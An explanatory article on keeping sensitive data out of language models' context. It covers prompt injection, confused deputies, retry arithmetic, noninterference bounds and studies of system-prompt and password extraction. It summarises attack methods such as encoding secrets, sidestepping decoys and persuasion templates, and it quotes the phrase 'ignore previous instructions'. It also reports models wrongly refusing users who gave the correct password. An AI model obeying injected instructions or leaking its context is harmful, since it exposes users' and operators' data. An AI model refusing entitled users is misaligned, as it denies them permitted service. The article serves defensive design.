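# Keeping sensitive data out of a language model's context: component isolation in LLM-based applications

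## What does a language model see inside an application, and who can read its output?

An application that contains a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has many other parts, including databases, a memory store, tools that look things up or send messages, and channels through which text leaves. A component is any part of the application that developers can control separately. Component isolation means designing the application so that software restricts which components can pass data to which others. It goes with data minimisation, which means giving each component only the data that its current task needs.

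For language models, both principles rest on the cautious assumption that someone may manage to extract anything the model can see. A developer who accepts this assumption keeps a customer's bank details out of the model's context instead of including them with an instruction not to reveal them. How much this caution matters depends on what text the model receives and where its output can end up, neither of which is visible in a chat window.

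### How an application assembles a request

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. It does the same in a chat. According to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*, application code keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template turns the list into one string, with control tokens that mark where each message starts and whose it is. For many models, the string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message.

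The context is all the text and images that a model receives for one response. The user's latest message is only a small part of it, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out. The rest comes from several places:

- the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions;
- the conversation so far, which the application supplies again with each new message;
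- retrieved documents, meaning passages that code has looked up in a collection such as a company's help pages (the usual name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG);
- memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions that code stores elsewhere and pulls back in;
- tool descriptions, which give the name, purpose and inputs of each tool the model can call;
- tool results, the data that comes back from those calls.

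Developers often supply these parts separately, but the model receives them combined. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the developer sends tool definitions and a system prompt in different fields, and Anthropic's service builds a single prompt from both. The tools run outside the model. In the sequence Anthropic describes, the model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the developer's code executes the request and returns the result to the model in a new message.

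OpenAI's (2025) guide to harmony, the text format of its gpt-oss models, includes a complete request, which the model receives as one unbroken string. The string begins with a system message that gives the date and the amount of reasoning wanted. It then contains a developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, descriptions of functions for finding the user's location and the weather, and the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The model's working note that it needs the weather function, its call to that function, and the result (sunny, 20 degrees) come next.

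*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describes each step of the loop. The runtime, the program around the model, waits for an event such as an incoming message. It fetches the session's history and any relevant memory, combines them with the tool descriptions into a system prompt, and starts a list with that prompt and the user's message. The model receives the list and generates output, which the runtime appends. If the output contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result, and sends the list to the model again. In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet without giving a location, and the runtime adds the location from memory.

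Ordinary code therefore selects what goes into the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this selection as happening each time an application passes something to the model, when code may clear out old tool results or replace a long history with a summary. In an agent, the model can also pick a file or write a database query, which brings in contents that the developer didn't choose. But the developer's code still determines which files and databases the tool can open, so a developer who connects a broad tool is in effect allowing anything it can return into the context.

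### What "hidden" means

Users see little of this material, and developers often call it hidden context. In *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), "hidden" means only that the product's interface does not display the text. The model still receives it and can use any of it in a reply.

How much of the model's output the user sees also depends on the application. In the harmony format, the model labels each piece of output with a channel. The "final" channel is for the user, "analysis" holds the model's reasoning, and "commentary" mostly carries tool calls. OpenAI advises developers not to show users the analysis channel, because its contents do not meet the safety standards of final answers. The application has to act on these labels after the model has produced the text. Pirch and colleagues note that what a user sees of an agent's transcript varies with the messaging channel, the verbosity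 setting and the gateway (the component that carries messages in and out). Intermediate messages that nobody meant to display can contain sensitive data.

Giving text a role does not stop a model from repeating it either. Harmony ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results, but the ranking only determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. Eric ran a small test with an open model, Gemma 4, and an invented internal policy containing three facts. The policy went into one of four places: the system prompt, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved note, or a tool description. For each place, Eric made five requests for a harmless public summary and five that also asked the model to reconstruct the hidden policy. None of the twenty harmless requests revealed any of the policy, but nineteen of the twenty extraction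 requests produced at least two of the three facts. An automatic search for the policy's exact code word would have caught only ten of those nineteen, because the model had inserted backslashes into the word in the other nine. The policy leaked from all four places, but five runs of each request type per place are far too few to show that one place is safer than another, and one model cannot represent all models.

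A language model's context has no access control, which is software that checks who is asking before it releases data or permits an action. A database with access control can show a clerk one customer's row and withhold another's, but no such check separates the passages in a context. Pirch and colleagues compare the context to the working memory of a computer process, which an operating system isolates from other processes. All four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

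### Who receives what the model writes

A language model's output includes the inputs it writes for tool calls as well as its replies to the user. Tool calls can send those inputs to other parties. A search query goes to a search company, an e-mail to its addressee, and a tracking request to a carrier. The user may never see these inputs.

Other models can also receive a model's output. Anthropic describes systems in which a lead agent hands work to sub-agents. A sub-agent may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anything in that summary enters the lead agent's context, and the lead agent can pass it on. Notes that an agent saves to memory can also bring a detail from one session into the context of a later one, when the agent may be working on an unrelated task.

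A model's inputs and outputs can also end up in logs, which the operator, the business that runs the application, usually wants for diagnosing failures. Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the documentation of a monitoring service, states that its agent integrations by default collect prompts, system instructions, responses, tool definitions, and the inputs and results of tool calls. Sentry's default filter, where the operator has it switched on, replaces e-mail addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a type of access key). It leaves the rest intact to keep conversations readable, so a home address or a remark about suspected fraud would remain. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has a similar logging facility. OpenAI's *Tracing module* lists record types for a model's input and output, tool calls, and hand-offs between agents.

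The company that provides the model may also keep a copy. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, though some customers can get approval to have their content left out. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain conversations by default, but it requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If its safety systems flag material, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. Anthropic is also introducing *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which stores data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Neither provider's retention terms cover outside services that an application calls through tools, which follow their own policies.

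Unlike the other recipients, logs can record the model's input as well as its output, so a customer's address can reach the log even if the model never outputs it.

Whether something is secret depends on who is reading. An in-context secret is sensitive data in the model's context that at least one reader of the output is not entitled to learn. For example, a customer's address is not secret if only that customer reads the output, but it is if the agent also sends an e-mail to a stranger.

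### Prompt injection and least privilege

Some people who can reach a model will try to get more out of it than they should. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker can type it into the conversation (direct prompt injection) or plant it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an e-mail or a shared document (indirect prompt injection). In the indirect case, the person using the application may not know about it. Prompt injection is first on the 2026 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation, and hidden context exposure is also on the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

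The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same sequence. Many agents have security rules in their instruction files, but Pirch and colleagues observe that only the model applies these rules, so later text in the context can bypass them. A withholding instruction, which tells the model not to reveal something, has the same weakness.

Least privilege is the older security principle that each user or program should have only the permissions its job requires. It limits what an attacker gains from a successful trick. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* applies the principle to language models by recommending that developers grant each task only the privileges it needs and enforce access rules in auditable systems separate from the model.

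### A shop's support assistant

Suppose an online shop puts a support assistant on its website, and a customer who has logged in asks where a parcel is. The developers built the first version quickly and gave the model everything that might come in useful. Before the customer's question reaches the model, the shop's code puts the following into the context:

- the customer's full record, with name, e-mail address, telephone number, home address, date of birth, the last digits of a payment card and all past orders;
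- staff notes on the account, including a fraud flag that an employee set after two doubtful refund claims;
- the carrier's API key, a password with which software can use the carrier's tracking service;
- a discount code that the shop gives only to customers whose parcels are more than a week late;
- the description of a tool that searches all orders, including those of other customers.

The system prompt also contains instructions never to mention the staff notes or the key, and to give out the code only when a customer qualifies.

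The shop is invented, but SecureFlag describes similar faults. In one example, a support chatbot's system prompt contains internal customer tiers and the rules for routing them, and an attacker uses the exposed rules to pose as a high-tier customer. In another, an application has an API key in its prompt or in a tool definition, and an attacker steals the key and uses it elsewhere.

A good answer would tell the customer that the parcel is at the local depot and should arrive on Thursday. The shop's data falls into the following groups, based on its relevance to that answer.

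| What the parcel question requires | Data in the first version |
|---|---|
| The data itself | This order's number, tracking status and expected delivery date |
| Only the result of a check | Account details that show whether the order belongs to this customer; the rule that decides who may have the discount code |
| Nothing | Telephone number, date of birth, card digits, past orders, staff notes, fraud flag, other customers' orders |
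| Use of a service, but not the password to it | The carrier's API key |

The discount code is hard to sort because most customers who ask about a parcel aren't entitled to it. The shop first needs to know whether the parcel is more than a week late, and the code belongs in the conversation only if it is. Whether the home address belongs there depends on the question. The assistant needs it to answer "which address did you send it to?" but not "where is my parcel?" Because a support assistant handles many tasks, the data has to be sorted separately for each one.

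Much of the data in the third row is there because pasting in a whole record is easier than picking out three fields. Anthropic advises developers to have tools return only the fields the model needs for its next step. The advice is meant to improve efficiency, since surplus text wastes context and makes the relevant part harder to find, but following it would also keep the date of birth out of the context.

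The API key belongs in its own row because anyone who learns it can query the carrier in the shop's name for as long as the key remains valid, without using the assistant again. The customer's date of birth, by comparison, reveals only one fact about one person.

The search tool is easy to overlook because no other customer's order is in the context when the conversation starts, but a single tool call can put one there. The customer could ask for a neighbour's order outright, or an attacker could plant an instruction in a field the tool returns, such as an order's delivery note, and wait for the model to read it.

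## Why is leaving data out safer than telling the model to keep it secret?

The shop can keep its fraud flag from the customer by leaving the flag in the context and telling the model to withhold it, or by changing the code so that the flag never reaches the model. The two approaches look the same in an ordinary conversation, but they differ when somebody tries to extract the flag or the model makes a mistake.

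The argument for leaving sensitive data out has four premises: the model's output can depend on anything in its context; outsiders can write part of that context; the model enforces no boundary between its developer's instructions and the text it processes; and an attacker who fails can easily try again. Not every application meets all four, and the argument is weaker for those that don't.

### What affects the output, and who writes it

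A language model calculates the probability of each next token from the tokens that came before. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), identifies the root of the problem as the model treating all text as one sequence to continue, without separating it into kinds. A developer therefore cannot mark a passage as usable for only one purpose. The shop might want the model to consult the fraud flag only when a customer asks for a refund, but it can only write that as an instruction and cannot enforce it within the model.

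Leaving the flag out is safer because a flag in the context could affect the output, and no software rules this out. Eric's test with Gemma 4, in which a policy leaked from all four places where it was stored, is consistent with this risk. The flag may well change nothing in an answer about a parcel at a depot, since most of a long context has little bearing on any one reply.

Anyone who types into a public chatbot writes part of its context, and the indirect ways to do so have multiplied. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* notes that early systems held a conversation between one user and one model, while conversations in current products may draw on many sources, including the open internet. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line of text telling the model in a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the application. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser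 in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could change what the browser's agent did, according to Fortune (2025). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, mentions instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and adds that an injection saved to memory or to a document collection can affect every later session that reads from it.

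This premise does not hold for every application. Isolation would be of little benefit in a program that summarises a company's own sales figures every night for a manager who is allowed to see all of them, because the program takes in no outside text and has no unauthorised reader. That changes as soon as someone adds customers' comments to the figures or sends the summary to a supplier.

### The confused deputy

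David C wrote the NCSC post to explain why prompt injection differs from SQL injection, although many security engineers find the comparison natural. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a form field. A carelessly written program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent and, in David C's words, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

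The post proposes a different comparison, to a fault called the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that holds privileges and acts for others. It is confused when someone with fewer privileges gets it to make a request that they could not make themselves. In the shop, a customer isn't allowed to search other people's orders, but the assistant's search tool is. If the customer gets the assistant to run the search, the order database returns the neighbour's order because the request came from a component that has permission.

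In conventional software, developers can fix a confused deputy by making it pass on the identity of whoever asked, so that the database checks that person's rights instead of the deputy's. A model cannot establish who is asking on its own, because its only evidence is text, which an attacker can also write. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* warns that if an application passes on the user's identity in the prompt, a skilled attacker can impersonate other users, so authentication has to run outside the model. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" whose weakness developers can reduce but not remove. If the secret is already in the context, the attacker doesn't need a tool call, because the model can reveal the secret in its reply.

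Model makers try to prevent prompt injection by training models to rank instructions above anything in the data that looks like an instruction, marking which passages are data, and running detectors for injected text. These measures help; David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is the weakest measure, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. But training a model to prefer its developer's instructions only gives it a tendency to do so, unlike a check that runs every time. Prompt injection may never be fully fixed, though this is not proven. David C writes that there is "a good chance" it will never get a proper fix. OpenAI, which would gain more than most from a fix, wrote in December 2025 that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved, as quoted in Fortune.

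Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and compared them with a vote of practitioners, which carried three-quarters of the weight. OWASP's explanation for the low count is that companies fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach the databases. That may be right, but it could also be that attackers seldom try injection or that victims seldom notice it, and public databases cannot show which explanation is correct. The count is relevant to how often attacks succeed at present, but it is not evidence that models have acquired a boundary that would make secrets safe in their context.

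### What a thousand attempts add up to

Suppose the withholding instruction works well, and the model gives up the secret in only 0.1% of attempts. (The figure is for illustration; Eric's extraction requests succeeded far more often.) If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because the attacker fails overall only by failing every time. With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000 this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The attacker passes the halfway mark at attempt 693, and 3,000 attempts bring the chance to 95%.

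| Chance of disclosure per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 (the data is not there) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model becomes ten times less likely to reveal a secret, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which a script may be able to make overnight. Secrets can also leak by accident, and a shop that handles thousands of chats a day has thousands of chances for that to happen.

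Real attempts are not independent, though, and the dependence can help either the attacker or the shop. It helps the shop if the application always picks the most probable next token, because the same prompt then gets much the same answer each time, and a thousand identical attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

Variation between targets also lowers the average chance that repeated attempts succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts to get forbidden answers out of models, using 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny success rates. Suppose one shop in ten has an assistant that leaks in 1% of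 attempts, and the other nine have assistants that never leak. The average leak rate is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts on each shop would break about 10% of them, compared with 63% if every assistant leaked at the average rate.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for this. If attack success rates across targets follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then the share of targets that survive *N* attempts falls in proportion to *N*^(−α) for large *N*. α is small when many targets are very hard to break. If α is one half, an attacker has to quadruple the number of attempts to halve the number of survivors. But a single operator cannot easily tell whether its own assistant is one of the hard targets, because a test of a few hundred prompts will usually miss a leak that occurs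 once in ten thousand.

An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt becomes more likely to succeed over time. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) compared such adaptive attacks with attacks that only paraphrased a prepared list of requests, on seven models from 2024 and 2025. Their targets included hidden system prompts, and they counted an extraction as successful when the recovered text closely matched the original. Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible. The paraphrasing attacks needed far more. OpenAI's advice to hide the analysis channel from users therefore has a security benefit as well.

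Attackers can't always retry easily. An attacker who plants instructions in an e-mail may never see what the model did with them, and so learns little from a failure. An attacker who extracts a supposed secret must also check whether the model invented it. They can test an API key on the carrier's service, but a fraud flag is hard to verify. Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker. David C notes that attackers usually have to hone an attack, so an operator who watches for failed tool calls may catch one early. NVIDIA advises limiting each user to the number of queries the application needs. Both measures reduce *k*. The premise that attackers can keep retrying is strongest for a public chatbot with free accounts, where the attacker sees every reply and nobody counts the attempts.

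### What mathematics can guarantee

The zeros in the bottom row of the table hold for any model and any attacker under a condition that can be stated exactly using information theory. Let *S* be the secret. Let *X* be everything that the model and its tools can reach, including the context, the memory store, the databases behind the tools, and whatever the model retains from training. Let *T* be the transcript of all the output the attacker sees, over as many conversations as the attacker likes. The mutual information *I*(*S*;*T*) measures, in bits, how much the transcript reveals about the secret on average. If it is zero, reading the whole transcript doesn't help the attacker guess the secret.

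The transcript is the product of three ingredients: *X*, the attacker's prompts, and the randomness in the model's choice of tokens. The randomness has nothing to do with the secret. The prompts can reflect only what the attacker already knew or has read in earlier replies. Whatever new information about *S* gets into *T* must therefore have come through *X*, and a standard result, the data-processing inequality, gives

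*I*(*S*;*T*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*X*).

If *S* is independent of *X*, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too. This holds for any prompts and any number of retries, even if the model were built to help the attacker as much as possible.

If *S* is in the context, the right-hand side becomes *H*(*S*), the entropy of the secret, which measures how uncertain its value is to someone who has not seen it. A random discount code of six letters and digits has an entropy of 31 bits. A fraud flag that staff set on one account in twenty has about 0.29 bits, because guessing "no flag" would usually be right. *H*(*S*) is useless as a limit on leakage, because it only means that the transcript cannot reveal more than the entire secret, and a reply that quotes the code reaches that limit. An instruction to withhold the secret may keep the actual leakage far below the limit, but how far depends on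 the model's behaviour. The developer can only estimate that by testing, which covers only the prompts the testers think of and the model version they have.

Kaneko and Baldwin connect this to the retries. If a secret is one of *K* equally likely strings and each query leaks at most *I* bits about it, an attacker who wants to be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time needs at least

((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

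queries. For the six-character code, with a tolerated error of 10% and a leak of a tenth of a bit per query, that comes to about 270. (Their better-known version, log(1/ε)/*I*, is a simplification for long secrets. It cannot hold literally for a yes-or-no secret, which one clear answer gives away.) As *I* approaches zero the required number of queries grows without limit, and at exactly zero no number is enough.

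Computer scientists defined this kind of separation precisely long before language models. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) described a system as a machine that takes commands from users, changes its state, and shows each user some output. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This holds if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands would leave the second group's output unchanged. SRI, the institute where they worked, credits the theory with providing a formal basis for military rules on multiple levels of secrecy.

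In the shop example, the test would compare a run in which an employee sets the fraud flag with one in which that action is deleted. If the flag never reaches the assistant or anything connected to it, the customer sees the same thing in both runs. Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, "the same" here means that each possible reply has the same probability. If the flag is in the context with an instruction to withhold it, the model's input differs between the runs, and nothing ensures that its replies will match. They may differ even if the model never mentions the flag, which is how covert leakage arises.

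Goguen and Meseguer also listed what their approach leaves out, including the inference of unauthorised facts from authorised ones, which they called the aggregation problem. Suppose the shop removes the flag but leaves the customer's refund claims in the context. Deleting the employee's action then changes nothing on the screen, so the system passes the noninterference test. Yet anyone who can get the model to list two refund claims in a month can make a fair guess at the flag. The mutual information is above zero because the flag and the claims are correlated, even though the flag is not in the context.

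Independence therefore requires more than deleting a field. Credentials usually meet this condition. The carrier's API key, for example, is a random string, and nothing else in the shop's data gives any information about it. Personal facts often fail the condition, because the name of the local depot narrows down the home address and a first name gives some indication of a person's age. The inequality still applies in such cases, with a bound somewhere between zero and the full entropy. The size of the bound depends on the data the developer has left in, regardless of how the model behaves.

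### Is the model like an employee who might be tricked?

Companies already trust fallible people with secrets, which suggests that they could trust a fallible model in the same way. OpenAI encourages this comparison. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) more than crude commands to override the instructions. OpenAI says it wants users to trust a ChatGPT agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes this phrase but considers comparing prompt injection to scams misleading.

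Much of the comparison between a model and a clerk holds. A caller who claims to be a courier with a damaged label can fool a clerk, and a similar story can fool a model, because the request looks like part of the job. Training helps but makes neither immune, so sensible employers also give the clerk access only to the accounts the clerk handles and require a second signature for large payments. A developer who follows their example is applying the principle of least privilege.

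A clerk who has refused the same caller three times in a morning will be suspicious of the fourth call and will probably warn a colleague. A model, by contrast, starts each new conversation with no record of earlier attempts unless the application supplies one, so the thousandth attempt is no harder than the first. The operator can partly compensate in ordinary code by counting failures per account and blocking the account, but an attacker can spread the attempts across many accounts.

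Clerks also have different habits, so a story that works on one may fail with another, whereas thousands of applications may run the same model, and a method that succeeds against one has a good chance against many. An attacker can also rent the model, give it an imitation of the shop's instructions, and practise without the shop seeing. Differences in the applications' prompts and tools make a method somewhat less likely to work on all of them, and a provider that learns of it can retrain the model for all its customers at once, which no employer can do with staff.

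Unlike a model, a person can be fired or prosecuted for giving away a customer's details. A person can also hang up and call back on a known number to check who is calling, but a model has no separate way to check who is asking unless the developer builds one.

An employer cannot make a clerk forget the accounts he handled last week, but the shop's code fills the model's context anew for each request, so the shop can decide each time what data the assistant will see. The reset that lets an attacker retry easily also makes it easy for the shop to withhold data. A company that relies on training and good instructions, as it would with an employee, will miss this option, which is better than anything it could do with people.

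### How the advice spread from passwords to the whole context

Security organisations have recommended leaving data out for about as long as companies have built products on these models. In its 2023 guide, NVIDIA tells developers to put nothing into the prompt template that the current user is not authorised to see, including retrieved documents, and to assume that a sufficiently motivated attacker can see whatever is there. Passwords, access tokens and API keys should never go in. The guide concludes, "Strict isolation of information is the best defense". It also describes a system that correctly fetches a document only its user may open, but then writes the request and the answer to a log that other people can read.

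OWASP's advice has become stricter. *LLM06*, an entry in one of its earlier lists, said that restrictions in the system prompt "can provide some mitigation" against disclosure, but warned that the model might not follow them. The 2025 edition has a separate entry for the system prompt, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials in systems that the model does not directly access. The entry says that training a model not to reveal its prompt can be effective but gives no guarantee.

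According to that entry, the fault also lies in storing a secret in the prompt or relying on the model to decide who may do what. A leaked prompt does limited harm in itself, and attackers can work out many of a chatbot's rules by using it and watching what it refuses. In one of the entry's examples, a bank's chatbot has a daily transfer limit of $5,000 written into its instructions. A customer who reads them may be able to get around the limit if only the chatbot applies it, but learns only the number if the bank's payment system enforces it.

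OWASP (2026) published its current list in August 2026, and the entry is now LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure. The renamed entry covers all hidden context, including tool descriptions and policy text fetched from document stores, rather than just the system prompt. In passages quoted by Invicti, OWASP says that developers should expect outsiders to find whatever the interface hides, and that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". The entry treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other attacks. For example, an attacker can learn from a leaked tool description which functions to target. Severity ranges from informational to critical, the latter applying when the exposed material could lead to code running on the operator's machines or large-scale data theft. SC Media reports that OWASP also recommends never using hidden context as the sole control on who is authorised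 to do something.

The 2026 list also applies this reasoning to actions. It tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, likewise calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. David C also recommends safeguards in ordinary code, including a rule that drops a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

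This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be, because NVIDIA, OWASP and the NCSC all reason from the same fact about how models process text, and OWASP's ranking is mostly a vote among people who share that reasoning. Read literally, OWASP's sentence would forbid any sensitive data in the context, so the shop's assistant could no longer tell a customer which address the parcel went to. NVIDIA's older rule instead depends on who is reading. The customer may see that address, so it can go into the context when the customer asks for it, provided that no one who isn't allowed to see it can read the log or the outgoing messages.

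## Can a model told to keep a secret be talked into revealing it?

Overt disclosure means that a model's output states a secret from its context, whether in full, in part or in paraphrase. Testers usually put a password in the system prompt, tell the model not to reveal it, and let people or programs try to extract it. Companies and researchers have run such tests since 2023. Early models revealed the password easily. The best current models refuse nearly every attempt, but many models still available do not, and attackers who kept trying have often succeeded even where most single attempts failed.

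### Password games and prompt extraction

Immersive Labs' *How People Trick Bots into Revealing Company Secrets* describes a public game that the cybersecurity company ran from June to September 2023, in which players tried to extract a password from a chatbot at each of ten increasingly hard levels. The company analysed 316,637 submissions from 34,555 participants. According to Techopedia's *AI May Be Smart, But it is Dumb*, 88% of participants beat at least one level and 17% beat all ten. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and the later levels added software controls meant to catch the password in its replies. Players got around these by having the model express the password in another form, such as a code, a clue or a foreign language. The 88% figure means little, since one easy level was enough to count, but the 17% is more informative because those players also beat the added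 controls.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) used a fixed list of requests, at most 105 per prompt, instead of human players. They tried to extract prompts from three collections on 11 models. An extraction succeeded if their best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. They recovered most of the prompts from every model, including 86% from GPT-4. The prompts were ordinary task instructions rather than passwords the models had been told to guard, so the study measured how readily models repeated their context more than how well they obeyed a prohibition.

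Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to tell whether extracted text was real or invented. It compares the answers to different requests, because a language model is unlikely to invent the same text repeatedly. When this checker was confident, it was usually right more than 90% of the time. The method works better for long texts than for a yes-or-no fraud flag.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held at a machine-learning security conference. Teams guarded a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. They could write their own instructions, filter the output with Python code, and have a language model filter it again. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot useless for other questions, which left 44 of the 72 submitted. Attackers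 broke all 44 at least once.

The winning defences planted decoy passwords in the prompt and deleted the real one if it appeared in a reply. Attackers responded by collecting the decoys, telling the model to disregard them, and asking for a description of each character, which the filters didn't recognise. Only 4% of the 137,063 chats ended with the right secret, so a team looking only at the success rate per chat would have thought its defence fairly good. Persistence within a chat also helped, as chats with four or more attacker messages made up 15% of the successes but only about 6% of the failures.

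### How much does the instruction itself help?

To find out how much an instruction to keep the system prompt secret helps, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, attacked the same models with and without it. They used an automated agent that learns which approaches work on each target. The targets were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, which were among the leading models in January 2026. The researchers scored how closely the recovered text matched the true system prompt in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match.

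The average score was 0.719 with no protection and 0.676, or 6% lower, with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. A much longer instruction, which described the known kinds of attack and how to answer them, lowered the average to 0.587. The simple instruction didn't help on Claude Opus 4.5, where the score rose slightly.

It is hard to judge harm from these scores. Two texts can score well above zero just because they cover the same subject. An attacker who has the gist of a prompt may still lack the one string that matters, such as an API key, although a paraphrase is enough to reveal a fraud flag or a refund rule.

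*Just Ask* also reports successful extraction from all 41 commercial models in a larger test, but this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison. For most of these models the true prompt isn't public, so Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts produced similar answers. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, and 68% yielded little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. A model could have produced much of that without a secret prompt. The controlled comparison suggests that a one-line instruction gives very little protection against an attacker who adapts.

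### When some users are entitled to the secret

Many applications hold data that they should give to some people and not others, such as a shop's discount code for customers whose parcels are late. A model guarding the code can err by giving it to the wrong customer or by refusing it to the right one.

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, used a benchmark named PasswordEval to measure how often models reveal confidential information to unentitled users and how often they withhold it from entitled ones. GPT-4o wrote the 500 scenarios. In each, the system prompt contains a piece of confidential information, such as the secret ingredient of a dish, and a password. The prompt instructs the model to reveal the information only to a user who supplies the password, and never to reveal the password itself. Every scenario comes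 with one request that includes the correct password and one that doesn't. A program searches each reply for the exact information and the exact password. The prompts included examples of correct behaviour, which made the GPT models less likely to refuse entitled users.

On plain requests, the seven closed models in the test, from OpenAI and Google, kept the secret from at least 99.8% of users without the password. But they revealed it to only 82% to 95% of users who gave the correct password. GPT-4o wrongly refused about one in six of them. Some of the small open models did badly at one or both of these tasks. Qwen-3 4B gave the secret to 95% of users with the password, but it handled only 63% of unauthorised requests correctly, mostly because it revealed the password.

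Sam and colleagues then added persuasion. Their most effective method was a fixed template that framed the request as hypothetical and educational and included a claim that no password rule applied. The table gives the percentage of requests that a selection of the models handled correctly.

| Model | No password, plain request | No password, with template | Correct password, plain request | Correct password, with template |
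|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 83.4 | 37.8 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 100 | 82.4 | 35.8 |
| o3 | 100 | 100 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 40.4 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.4 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4 | 15.0 | 92.6 | 90.0 |

The template had opposite effects on different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled plain requests perfectly, but with the template it revealed the information or the password about 60% of the time. GPT-4o still disclosed nothing, but it now also refused most of the entitled users. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training had taught its models to refuse anything that resembled a known manipulation. GPT-4o's perfect score for secrecy is therefore less impressive, because a model that refused everybody would get the same score. Only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded well both to users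 who were entitled to the information and to users who weren't.

Two other methods were less effective on most models. One appended a string of characters optimised by computer to make the model comply, and the other used a language model to rewrite the request after each failure. Sam and colleagues developed both attacks on Llama-3 8B and reused the results on the other models, so the figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve by developing the attacks on the target model itself.

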